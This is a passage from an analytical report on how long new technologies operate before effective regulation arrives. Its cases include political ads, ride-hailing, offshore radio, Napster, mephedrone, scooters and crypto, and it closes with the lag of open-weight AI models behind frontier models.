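The Brexit case is less clear. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes. Vote Leave and BeLeave together paid AggregateIQ about £3.4 million (then some $4.9 million), so the ads would have needed to produce 260 net votes per $1,000 to account for the whole margin. But ads were cheaper in 2016. If Cummings's figure of a billion is right, they cost about $5 per thousand views, a fifth of the American price in 2020. Adjusting for that raises the upper limit to roughly 150 votes, well short of 260. Voters may also have been easier to persuade in a referendum, where many had no settled party loyalty to guide them. The ads probably did not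 decide the result, but an experiment from a polarised American election is not enough to rule that out.

### The platforms acted first

The first broad restrictions came from the platforms. In May 2018, Facebook began requiring buyers of American political ads to prove their identity and location. It also began putting the ads in a public archive with information about spending and audiences. Twitter and Google opened archives that summer. Facebook's change is probably the effective response in the United States, because advertisers who followed the rules could no longer advertise secretly. It came about five and a half years after advertisers could first upload lists of voters, and almost three years after the IRA bought its first ads. The checks were weak at first, and in October 2018 Vice News reporters got approval to run ads in the names of all 100 US senators.

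Senators introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017, before Facebook acted. The bill would have extended the broadcast rules to online ads and required large platforms to keep public files. It stalled despite support from Facebook and Twitter, and later versions also stalled.

The FEC began considering new disclaimer rules in 2011 and adopted them in December 2022. They took effect the following March and cover paid ads on websites, apps and other digital platforms. If a full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of an ad, the advertiser can use a shorter one and make the rest accessible with one click. Google had proposed a similar arrangement in 2010.

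| Response | Took effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's own rules | May 2018 in the United States | Buyers prove their identity, and ads go into a public archive |
| FEC disclaimer rule | March 2023 | Paid online political ads state who paid |
| British digital imprints | November 2023 | Digital campaign material names its promoter |
| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | Ads carry labels with the sponsor and cost, and targeting faces strict limits |

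Britain's Electoral Commission had recommended digital imprints, the online equivalent of the publisher's name on a leaflet, since 2003. The new law requiring them covers paid ads from anyone and some unpaid material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners.

### The EU rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Commission proposed its regulation in 2021, and the final version restricts foreign funding of political ads. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual revenue, according to 24 Chasa's *У нас няма кой да глобява по новия регламент на ЕС*. Meta and Google decided to stop selling political ads in the EU. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) calls the requirements unworkable. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale, according to Reporter.gr's *TTPA*.

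The regulation did not require the companies to leave. According to El HuffPost's *La UE confirma un examen a las plataformas digitales*, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, made this point to members of the European Parliament, some of whom suspected the companies of trying to pressure the EU into weakening the law. He said the Commission was examining the effects. The law was intended to make advertising more transparent, but it also led Google to remove its public archive of political ads, which held seven years of records that researchers had used.

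Many political ads have got past Meta's ban. In Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election, researchers found at least 2,457 election ads that had passed Meta's checks, many from candidates' official accounts. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but did not check whether they were candidates. Google, which verified its advertisers' identities, let far fewer through.

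The withdrawal may have hurt some parties more than others. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) notes that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group, which tracks online political ads, argues that the ads' disappearance probably helped the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026. However, the American experiments suggest that losing the ads would have changed few votes.

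Governments have enforced the regulation unevenly. In March 2026, five months after it began to apply, Bulgaria had not named an authority to impose fines. Anyone can also still spread political messages through unpaid posts. Before Bulgaria's April election, 24 Chasa reported on a monitoring study that described a network of fan pages and groups promoting former president Rumen Radev. The network had over 1.3 million memberships, according to the study. The IRA had reached most of its audience in much the same way, through pages people followed and posts they shared.

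## How long do such windows last?

The windows described so far run from seven months for ride-hailing in California to more than a decade for stablecoins. These cases differ in so many ways that comparing them does little to explain why one window lasts longer than another. Ride-hailing within the United States allows a fairer comparison, because much the same service reached every state within a few years and each state had to decide how to respond.

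*Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids* (Deerfield and Elert, 2023) measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after companies began offering it there, often illegally. The waits varied widely. *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019), a dissertation, says Uber and Lyft arrived in Colorado in September 2013, nine months before the state passed the country's first law legalising ride-hailing. Maryland took 27 months from Uber's launch in Baltimore, and Georgia took about three years from Uber's launch in Atlanta.

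### Counting the states that had not acted

If some states had not acted by the end of the study, researchers know only that those states waited at least that long. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, and the same term applies to patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial. Leaving these cases out would make the average wait too short, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

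Deerfield and Elert used survival analysis, which deals with this by calculating how many of the cases still waiting at a given point reach the event soon afterwards. Rosebrook's counts of state ride-hailing laws illustrate the method.

| Period | States without a law at the start | States that passed one | Share of waiting states that acted | Share of all states still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
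| 2014–2015 | 50 | 26 | 52% | 48% |
| 2016 | 24 | 14 | 58% | 20% |
| 2017–2018 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 2% |

The last column is the product of the shares that did not act, so 0.48 × 0.42 × 0.10 gives about 0.02. Only Oregon had still not acted at the end of 2018, so it is right-censored. If Rosebrook had stopped in 2016, ten states would have been right-censored. They would still have counted among the waiting states in the first two rows, so the method uses what is known about them without requiring a guess about when they would act.

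This table follows the calendar, which is unfair to states that the companies reached late. Deerfield and Elert instead started each state's clock when ride-hailing arrived there. Researchers can then relate the waits to the states' characteristics, commonly with a model of this form:

rate at which waiting states act = baseline rate × exp(b × characteristic)

Deerfield and Elert found that states that already regulated business more lightly tended to legalise ride-hailing sooner. They had expected this from public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and interest groups pursue their own advantage. According to the theory, existing rules create groups that profit from them and will resist an exception for a newcomer.

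The result is a correlation, and lightly regulated states differ from others in more than their rules. Rosebrook found that states with more unionised workforces were slower to pass laws. In her model, each extra percentage point of workers in a union lowered the odds of passing a law in a given year by about 16 percent. A state with 6.8 percent of its workers in unions had a predicted 6 percent chance of passing one in 2014, compared with 0.6 percent for a state with 20 percent of its workers in unions. If lightly regulated states also tend to have weaker unions, the two studies may partly have measured the same thing.

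Legalisation is also different from an effective response. Uber wanted these laws and helped to write many of them, so a state that passed one quickly may simply have been easy to persuade. British Columbia was slower to legalise ride-hailing than almost any American state, but it responded effectively within months. According to *Vancouver and Uber*, the province used existing regulations to block Uber in 2012 and then kept every ride-hailing service out until January 2020.

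Even the number of states that had legalised ride-hailing depends on the definition. Graves, Rizer and Kane (2018), in *Beyond Legal Operation*, reported that the companies offered legal rides in all 50 states, including Oregon. Mobility Lab, which covers transport policy, explains that where a state has no rules, companies can operate legally if a local government has set up a framework, as Portland had. A year later, R Street's *Testimony on Ridesharing in Louisiana* counted only 45 states with a framework that permitted the service. The lower count probably leaves out states that had regulated drivers' insurance without authorising the business. New York had a statewide law, but the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, notes that the law let large cities and counties opt out. Whether Oregon's window had closed therefore depends on whether it ends with legal rides or with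 a state law.

### Why home rentals took longer

By the end of 2018, 49 states had regulated ride-hailing, but only 22 had regulated short-term rentals such as those on Airbnb. By Rosebrook's count, 21 of those 22 did so by statute. Both businesses began in the San Francisco area around the 2008 recession, entered cities without asking permission and could rally satisfied users. Neither was clearly aligned with one political party.

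Rosebrook argues that each issue went to the level of government that already handled its central problem. For ride-hailing, that problem was insurance, because an ordinary car policy might not cover a driver who was working. American states have long regulated insurance, and a federal law of 1945 confirmed their role. Insurers could also sell new policies, so they had a reason to settle with the ride-hailing companies.

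In October 2014, a few months after Colorado's law, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, circulated a draft bill with similar terms. Insurers and ride-hailing companies later agreed on common wording. All 49 state laws require insurance, in very similar language and often with the same dollar amounts. A legislator could present the bill as a technical agreement that other states had already accepted.

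The central problem with rentals was how people could use a house in a residential street, which American cities decide through zoning. The neighbours could not move away from the noise, and they voted in local elections. Ready-made bills made little difference. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group, drafted one to stop cities from restricting rentals, but only Arizona and Idaho adopted it with slight changes. ALEC and the hotel industry both circulated drafts in 2016, but states were still slow to act.

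Many states may also have felt less need for a statute because they could collect lodging taxes without one. By late 2018, Airbnb had signed agreements with 44 states to collect these taxes from its hosts. Rosebrook argues that once states were sure of this revenue, they left the rest of the regulation to cities.

The low count of state laws therefore does not mean that 28 states ignored home rentals, and a state law did not necessarily restrict anyone. Some Florida cities had rules on short-term rentals as early as 2003, before Airbnb existed. In 2011 the state barred cities from banning such rentals or treating them differently from other homes, although it left older ordinances in place. The law gave more freedom to property owners in cities without an older ordinance.

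Rosebrook found no good evidence that party control, lobbying or action by a state's largest city explained which states acted first on ride-hailing. This is a weak basis for ruling out those factors, since there are only 50 states and most acted within two years of each other.

### Offshore radio and Napster

British law gave the BBC a monopoly on domestic radio in the early 1960s, and agreements with the music industry limited how many records it could play. In March 1964, the Irish music promoter Ronan O'Rahilly began broadcasting pop music from a ship anchored off Suffolk. His station, Radio Caroline, was outside British territorial waters, so it needed no British licence. Others followed, and the "pirate" stations soon had millions of listeners. A ship and a transmitter cost far more than a jitney, but they were a cheap way to reach a national audience.

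Britain could have copied the Nordic countries, which outlawed offshore stations in 1962, after Radio Mercur had started broadcasting to Denmark from a ship in 1958. But the Labour government elected in October 1964 had a majority of only four seats, and closing the stations would have annoyed many young voters. It introduced a bill in July 1966, after winning a much larger majority.

The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act took effect in August 1967, 41 months after Radio Caroline's first broadcast. Parliament could not easily govern a foreign ship on the high seas, so the Act made it an offence for people in Britain to supply offshore stations, work for them or buy advertising on them. Most of the stations closed at once. Caroline continued with supplies from the Netherlands until March 1968, when a Dutch company towed its ships away over unpaid bills.

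Some stations had used abandoned wartime forts in the Thames Estuary instead of ships. Late in 1966, courts convicted operators of two of these stations under a 1949 licensing law, after deciding that the forts were inside territorial waters. The convictions came about 30 months after the first fort station opened, so having a law that already applied saved less than a year.

Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old student, released Napster in June 1999. The program let people find songs on one another's computers and copy them for free. American record companies sued in December, only six months later. They did not have to wait for new legislation because existing copyright law allowed them to bring the case themselves.

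The court case took much longer. A judge ordered Napster to stop the copying in July 2000, but an appeals court suspended her order two days later. In February 2001 the appeals court mostly agreed with her, and in March she ordered Napster to block songs the record companies identified. Use fell sharply that spring, and Napster shut the service down in July. The window lasted 21 months if it closed with the March order and 25 if it closed with the shutdown.

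Napster's central index of songs made this possible, because blocking a song there hid it from every user. Gnutella, released in March 2000, had no central index to block. People who wanted free music moved to it and other programs, so the window for file-sharing as a whole stayed open for years after Napster closed.

### Mephedrone and shared scooters

Mephedrone is a stimulant with effects similar to those of ecstasy. Chemists first made it in 1929, but it did not go on sale online until about 2007. Britain's drug laws did not list it, so websites could sell it openly, often labelled as plant food. It became popular in Britain during 2009.

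In March 2010, newspapers linked mephedrone to the deaths of two teenagers in Scunthorpe. Within two weeks the government announced a ban, which took effect on 16 April. Toxicology tests reported in May found that neither teenager had taken the drug. The ban ended the legal trade at once. Dealers took over some of the sales, and users reported paying about twice as much as before.

Ministers could act this fast because they only had to add a substance to an existing list, with Parliament's approval. But chemists could get around the list by changing a molecule slightly. Sellers quickly moved on to naphyrone, another stimulant, which Britain banned that July. In 2016 Parliament outlawed the supply of nearly all psychoactive substances, with exemptions for some such as alcohol, so that sellers could no longer avoid a ban by switching to a new variant.

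The European Union acted later, in December 2010, when its governments decided that every member state should control mephedrone. The drug had first appeared in Europe about three years earlier. Under the rules of the time, experts had 12 weeks to assess a drug's risks, and member states had up to a year to carry out a ban. New rules cut these limits to six weeks and six months. They applied from November 2018, more than five years after the Commission first proposed a faster procedure in September 2013.

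Shared electric scooters had one of the shortest windows. In September 2017, the company Bird placed scooters on the pavements of Santa Monica, California, without the city's permission. Riders unlocked them with a phone and left them wherever their trip ended. The city filed criminal charges in December. Bird agreed to pay more than $300,000 in February 2018, and that September the city began a permit scheme that limited the number of scooters.

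San Francisco responded faster. Bird and two rivals, Lime and Spin, arrived in late March 2018. By mid-April the city attorney had ordered them to stop operating unlawfully, and workers were impounding scooters that blocked pavements. The city then required permits and told the companies to remove their scooters from the streets by 4 June. They did so, a little over two months after arriving. Investors valued Bird at $2 billion that June, so it was not a small group by then.

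### The cases side by side

The table orders the windows from shortest to longest, using the minimum length that the dates support. A dagger marks a date that depends on the definition used, and the final column gives a range where the choice of definition matters. Figures in brackets are the number of months from availability to the first response.

| Case | Availability date | First response | Effective response | Length of window |
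|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooters, San Francisco | March 2018 | April 2018 (1) | June 2018 | 2 months |
| Ride-hailing, California | July 2010 or June 2012† | October 2010 or August 2012† (2–3) | January or September 2013† | 7–38 months |
| Ride-hailing, Vancouver | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 | Under 12 months |
| Scooters, Santa Monica | September 2017 | December 2017 (3) | September 2018 | 12 months |
| Mephedrone, Britain | Late 2007 or early 2009† | April 2010 (15–29) | April 2010 | 15–29 months |
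| Jitneys | By July 1914† | February to April 1915† (7–9) | January 1916 or June 1917† | 18–35 months |
| Napster | June 1999 | December 1999 (6) | March or July 2001† | 21–25 months |
| Token sales, United States | July 2015 | December 2017 (29) | December 2017 or November 2018† | 29–40 months |
| Bitcoin exchanges, United States | July 2010 | March 2013 (32) | March 2013 or August 2015† | 32–61 months |
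| Silk Road | January 2011 | October 2013 (33) | October 2013† | 33 months for the site, but the wider trade continued |
| Offshore radio, Britain | March 1964† | Late 1966 (about 32) | August 1967 | 41 months |
| Targeted political ads, United States | November 2007 or late 2012† | May 2018 (66–126) | May 2018 | 66–126 months |
| Stablecoins, EU | October 2014 | June 2024 (116) | December 2024 | 122 months |
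| Stablecoins, United States | October 2014 | February 2021† (76) | Main duties due by January 2027 | More than 140 months, right-censored |

In 11 of the 14 rows, the shortest defensible window is under four years. The order within that group is uncertain. California's window is either seven or 38 months, depending on the dates chosen, a bigger difference than that between most neighbouring rows.

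A quick first response did not always close the window quickly. Record companies sued Napster within six months, but users could copy songs freely for at least another 15 months. The British government did not respond to mephedrone for a year or more, but its first response was effective. Comparing only the time to first response would make the record companies seem much faster than the government, although the two windows were of similar length.

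### What goes with a short window

The clearest pattern is that windows tend to be shorter when people use the technology on city streets. The shortest defensible windows range from two to 18 months in the five street cases, and from 15 to more than 140 months in the other nine. A scooter company has to leave its scooters where city workers can pick them up, and a jitney driver has to stop where a police officer can see him. A city can also act without waiting for a national government. Offshore radio is an exception. Everyone knew where the ships were anchored, but British officials had no power to board them.

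However, all five street cases involve transport, which cities and states had licensed for decades. Comparing these cases therefore cannot separate the effect of place from that of existing authority.

Existing authority removes some of the steps in a response, but it does not guarantee speed, because officials still have to want to act. British Columbia blocked Uber within months under regulations it already had. Maryland's Public Service Commission already governed Baltimore's taxis, but a judge did not rule that Uber was subject to the commission's rules until 15 months after the company launched there. The Federal Election Commission had authority over paid online ads from 2006 but could not agree on how to use it.

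Visible victims seem to create some of that will. Britain banned mephedrone a month after the Scunthorpe deaths, and the timing was not affected by the fact that the drug hadn't caused them. By contrast, few people could tell in 2017 that Tether lacked the dollars to back its tokens, or that an ad had misled someone else. But visible harm may shorten only the last part of a window. Mephedrone had been on sale for more than two years before the newspapers took it up.

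An organised incumbent speeds the response most when it can start the case itself. Record companies could sue Napster and German taxi firms could sue Uber, and both did so within months. Britain's record industry also disliked the offshore stations, but it needed Parliament to change the law and waited more than three years. Incumbents can also slow the response. The unions and taxi companies that opposed ride-hailing wanted to delay its legalisation, so Rosebrook's finding about unionised states is consistent with the German case, even though the law came late in those states and early in Germany.

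Pressure on a gatekeeper can end a window quickly, because a few companies can cut off many users at once. Crypto exchanges removed Tether's token for European customers within months of the EU's rules applying, and the offshore stations lost their British advertisers overnight. The window's total length depends on how soon someone applies that pressure. Facebook could have checked the identity of political ad buyers from the day it began selling the ads, but it did so only after a scandal.

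### Windows that nobody recorded

The table has only 14 rows, and several are related. The same few companies and cities appear more than once, and San Francisco's experience with Uber probably helped it respond quickly to scooters. With five possible explanations and so few cases, some apparent patterns would turn up by chance.

The larger problem is that people write about delays when the delays are striking. If an inspector stops a new business in its second week, the owner may give up and leave no record but a letter. Suppose officials stop 60 of 100 new uses after two months each, and the other 40 last 30 months each. A historian who finds only the 40 will report an average of 30 months, but the true average is (60 × 2 + 40 × 30) ÷ 100, or about 13 months. British Columbia's early block on Uber is well documented partly because economists later needed a large city without ride-hailing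 to compare with cities that had it.

Windows that are still open cause the opposite error. Researchers can list a technology as a case of slow response only after someone notices that it needs one, so the longest windows may be missing too. The state comparisons avoid much of this error because Deerfield and Elert, like Rosebrook, studied the states as a group instead of picking out the slow ones. But both studies began with businesses that had already spread across the country, so neither shows how often officials stop a new service in the first city it tries.

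## Who keeps the gains once rules arrive?

A group can operate for years without effective rules and still keep none of the gains. Uber and Sidecar won the same legal permission in California in 2013, but Sidecar closed two years later, while Uber became one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Other groups never won permission, and some owners sold their businesses before anyone had decided whether to permit them.

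### Changing the law as a business plan

Some companies plan from the start for the arrival of rules. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for going into a business whose plan depends heavily on changing the law. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal. American carmakers have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, for example, but nobody founded those companies to repeal them. Tesla, by contrast, decided early that it had to sell its electric cars directly to buyers, although many states made manufacturers sell through independent dealers.

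Regulatory entrepreneurs typically begin in a legal grey area. Even if a rule seems to forbid the business, the company can argue that the officials who wrote it could not have had such a business in mind. A reliable promise not to enforce the old law is as useful to the company as a new one.

The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride. The fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel returned much of their revenue to players as prizes and each spent more than $100 million on television advertising. When New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in 2015, both replied that he was taking a game away from hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers.

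Finally, Uber gets its users to lobby for it. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved, who received hundreds of emails within days. In New York, where Mayor de Blasio wanted to limit the company's growth, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. The button showed a 25-minute wait for every car and linked to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

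These episodes do not show how much the emails mattered. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists in Virginia, and the state's transport secretary told the department within 48 hours to leave Uber's drivers alone. The New York victory was temporary, since the city froze new licences for most ride-hailing cars in 2018.

### Who can use the strategy

Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to work only when the business, its finances and the law it wants to change meet certain conditions.

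| | More likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Software that can add users at almost no cost | A service tailored to each customer |
| Contact with users | Frequent use of an app that records where people live | Rare contact and little information |
| Popularity | Affluent customers, plus workers with sympathetic stories | A product that few people can afford |
| Money | Investors who will accept years of losses | Owners who need a profit soon |
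| Penalty | Fines on the company | Prison for its executives |
| Level of government | City or state | National |
| Who decides | Elected officials | Judges |

Affluent users help a company because American policy is more likely to change when high earners want it to. Influencing state and local politics also costs less than influencing national politics, and a company can choose where to fight. When Portland resisted Uber, the company launched across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs, until it surrounded the city. Mobile-payment companies have been more cautious than ride-hailing ones because some states treat running an unlicensed money-transfer business as a felony, which can lead to prison.

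Napster was popular and could grow quickly, but its popularity didn't help when it had to defend itself in federal court under national copyright law. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, also lost a copyright case, in the Supreme Court in 2014, and went bankrupt. But the makers of video recorders won their copyright case in the Supreme Court in 1984. Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, a year after it began lobbying hard, but only after its largest competitor had switched sides.

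Most of these conditions favour well-funded companies with popular products. A small group can write software that spreads quickly, but it must usually raise a lot of money to subsidise its prices, pay its fines and hire lobbyists, so it is no longer small financially by the time it is too big to ban.

Barry and Pollman built their list largely from prominent companies, so it may explain known successes better than it predicts new ones. Money alone is not enough. In 2015 a group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise recreational marijuana and give the measure's backers the exclusive right to grow it, but voters rejected it.

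### What user campaigns achieved

In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2024) tested whether mobilising users changes policy. They followed American states from 2012 to 2019 and recorded the years in which ride-hailing companies asked users to petition the state government. They then looked at whether the state had legalised ride-hailing and how strictly it protected passengers.

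They measured strictness by counting how many of four rules a state had adopted:

- more insurance than the companies had agreed with insurers in 2015
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- a commercial licence for drivers
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

The companies opposed all four because the rules would raise costs or make it harder to recruit drivers.

States with petitions legalised ride-hailing at about 4.7 times the rate of otherwise similar states, but they also adopted about 76 percent more of the four rules on average. With conventional lobbying, by contrast, an increase of one standard deviation in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists went with an almost 50 percent higher chance of legalisation and rules that were about 20 percent less strict.

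Companies choose where to run petitions, and they may have picked states where they already expected a hard fight. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this using protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb met similar opposition in similar places but wanted different laws, so its hosts' protests could help predict where Uber would run petitions without directly affecting ride-hailing bills. They then added the difference between Uber's actual and predicted petitioning to their main model. The correction fails if a legislature's general attitude to such companies affected both sets of laws, so the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

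They also examined why petitions might lead to stricter rules. The companies might have accepted the rules in exchange for legalisation, but petitions were also associated with stricter rules passed later, which counts against this explanation. The link appeared only where users could edit the message they sent, so some users may have asked for protections that Uber did not want. It was also stronger where legislators faced closer elections and where the press discussed passenger safety.

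Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then declined sharply, while it kept hiring more lobbyists. By 2016 it had 370 in 44 states. The company may have learned that petitions could backfire, although it also had fewer states left to persuade. Stricter rules probably hurt Uber less than they would hurt a small competitor, which would have to spread the cost of insurance and checks over fewer rides.

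### Political money

A company can turn its profits into political influence even without millions of devoted users. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes regulation of any new industry as a race, in which officials learn about the industry's harms by watching it grow, but growth also gives the industry the power to stop them from acting. That power can come from money, public sympathy, the number of voters who depend on the industry, or supporters in the right electoral districts. Crypto companies relied mainly on money, and Callander notes that they became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

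The crypto industry campaigned mainly through Fairshake, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from the exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple, both of which the SEC was suing at the time, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and two sister committees spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and roughly nine in ten of the candidates they supported won. Many of those candidates were likely to win anyway, so the success rate is weak evidence of influence.

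The committees made their largest single effort in Ohio, where they spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by about 206,000 votes. Researchers have estimated that television advertising produces a swing of six votes per $1,000. At that rate, $40 million would buy a swing of 240,000 votes, slightly more than the margin. But this was one of the most expensive Senate races ever, and the last advertisement in such a race probably achieves much less than the first. Donald Trump also carried Ohio by 11 points.

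In California's Senate primary, Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter. She finished with about 15 percent of the vote, less than half the share of either candidate who advanced, so she would probably have lost even without the advertisements.

Policy moved quickly in the industry's favour after the election. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and later ended several others. In June the Senate passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law, by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour.

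Fairshake's spending cannot directly explain the change at the SEC, because the president appoints the agency's leaders and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Trump had promised friendlier regulation during his campaign, his family had its own crypto business, and some of Fairshake's donors supported him separately. The spending more likely affected Congress, where members had seen what happened to Brown and might have feared the same. But the stablecoin bill also had support for other reasons, including demand for US government debt, and voting records offer little evidence of whether members feared future advertisements.

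Fairshake entered 2026 with about $190 million for that year's congressional elections. But the CLARITY Act, which the industry wanted even more, failed to advance in the Senate seven weeks before the elections. That money did not resolve the dispute over whether senior officials should profit from crypto. The 2026 election results came too late to explain any of the 2025 policy changes.

### Four outcomes

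Small groups that profit from a window can end up in one of four positions.

| Outcome | Examples | What happened to the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Legalised and kept | Uber and Lyft in the United States, Tether | The companies carried on, with some new costs |
| Legalised but taken by a better-funded rival | Sidecar, and in a looser sense Britain's offshore radio stations | Others won most of the customers |
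| Punished | Napster, Silk Road | Courts closed the business, and the state sometimes took the money |
| Cashed out before the response | The founders of YouTube | The buyer took on the legal risk |

Legalisation can be reversed or eroded. Airbnb won concessions in many cities, but residents came to blame it for noise and higher rents, and New York began strictly enforcing its limits on short-term rentals.

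Britain's offshore stations never became legal, but they showed that pop radio had an audience, which the much larger BBC then served. The BBC launched Radio 1, a national pop station, less than seven weeks after the 1967 Act closed most of the offshore stations, and hired several of their presenters.

YouTube had fewer than 70 employees when Google bought it for $1.65 billion in 2006. Users had uploaded a great deal of copyrighted television, and a few months later the media company Viacom sued for more than $1 billion. Google spent seven years on the case before settling. The founders might have kept their gains anyway, since Google won the main rulings, but by selling they avoided paying for the defence. People who sell early and quietly rarely appear in histories of regulation, so keeping gains this way is probably more common than the known cases suggest.

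### Prosecutions and pardons

Criminal cases against crypto founders show that punishment can also be temporary.

| Founder | Business | Sentence | Pardoned by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Ulbricht | Silk Road | Life in prison (2015) | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed | BitMEX, a derivatives exchange | Probation and fines of $10 million each (2022) | Yes, in March 2025 |
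| Changpeng Zhao | Binance, the largest exchange | Four months in prison and a $50 million fine (2024) | Yes, in October 2025 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022 | 25 years (2024) | No |
| Alex Mashinsky | Celsius, a crypto lender | 12 years (2025) | No |
| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill | Samourai Wallet, software that hid the source of bitcoins | Five and four years (2025) | No |
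| Do Kwon | Terraform Labs, which issued TerraUSD | 15 years (2025) | No |

Bankman-Fried, Mashinsky and Kwon had deceived customers or investors. Zhao and the BitMEX founders had pleaded guilty to failing to keep proper controls against money laundering, which many in the industry regarded as a regulatory dispute. The White House described Zhao's prosecution as part of the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Critics noted that Binance had received a $2 billion investment earlier in 2025, paid in a stablecoin issued by the Trump family's company, though the timing does not prove a connection.

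The type of offence does not explain every case. Rodriguez and Hill admitted conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and had not been convicted of defrauding their users, yet both went to prison. They had far less money and political access than Zhao. Seven cases are too few to show that wealth decided who received a pardon.

A pardon also restores less than legalisation does. It ends the punishment but does not normally return money already paid to the Treasury. Binance's penalties of about $4.3 billion were separate from Zhao's sentence. Ulbricht went free after more than 11 years in custody, but the government had long since sold the bitcoins from his laptop.

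### Is it wrong to break a rule in order to change it?

Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, argues that in a democracy this strategy is presumptively unethical. Every business expects others to respect its property, and most of its property rights exist only because the law defines them. Business regulations are part of the same system, since they set the terms on which owners may compete. A hotel owner, for example, is entitled to face only rivals that operate legally. A landlord who rents flats illegally violates that entitlement while still expecting the police to protect the flats.

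Hughes accepts that people may break a plainly unjust law, such as one requiring racial segregation. But he thinks a business must obey a rule it dislikes if three conditions hold:

- reasonable people can defend the rule in good faith
- the business could try to change it through a democratic process, even a flawed one
- the business has, and relies on, substantial property rights.

Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in the Miami area as a cost of doing business. Hughes argues that paying the fines did not make their conduct acceptable, because they were still competing on terms unavailable to law-abiding rivals. His conditions are hardest to meet for wealthy companies with good access to politicians, which are also the most likely to get the law changed. A group with little property and no political access has a better excuse for breaking the law but is much less likely to change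 it.

Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), is more favourable. Old regulations often protect established firms, and the public rarely pays attention to them. If Uber had obeyed its first order to stop, few people in San Francisco would have tried the service or known what they were missing. By operating first, a company lets the public judge from experience and forces officials to reconsider the rule. Within days of a campaign by Uber's users, a county commissioner in Miami withdrew a bill that the company opposed.

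Kang does not claim that these companies are underdogs or that they deserve to win. His argument depends on officials who answer to voters, so it does not apply when a competitor sues. The public can also oppose the companies. Electric scooter companies copied Uber's methods and even shut down service in Santa Monica to rally users, but many residents disliked the scooters, and the city was able to regulate them.

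The petition study gives Kang some support, since public involvement was associated with passenger protections that the companies had opposed. However, a company that sells rides below cost does not give the public a fair trial of its service. It also contacts its own customers and drivers through its app, while taxi drivers and neighbours have to organise themselves.

Austin came closest to the public judgement Kang has in mind. In May 2016 its residents voted on the city's rules for ride-hailing drivers, including fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft spent heavily on the campaign, lost 56 percent to 44 and left the city. A year later, the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules with a state law the companies preferred, and both returned.

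## How quickly do AI capabilities reach small groups?

The date when small groups can first use an AI capability is hard to determine. The company that developed the model may control who can use it and for what, the model may cost too much to run, and people with access may not know how to get good results from it.

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come mainly from a few American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most are closed, meaning that the company keeps the trained parameters to itself and customers send requests over the internet. A small group can often use a closed model on the day of its release if the company permits the use. If not, the company can refuse requests or ban the customer. Companies can't block uses of an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. For uses that AI companies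 try to block, how soon small groups get a capability therefore depends mostly on how long a comparable open-weight model takes to appear.

### The lag behind the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used this score to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in the world. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

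That method favors open-weight models because it counts small differences as ties. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the two count as tied because their margins of error overlap. When Epoch AI required an open-weight model to score higher than the closed model, the average lag rose to six months.

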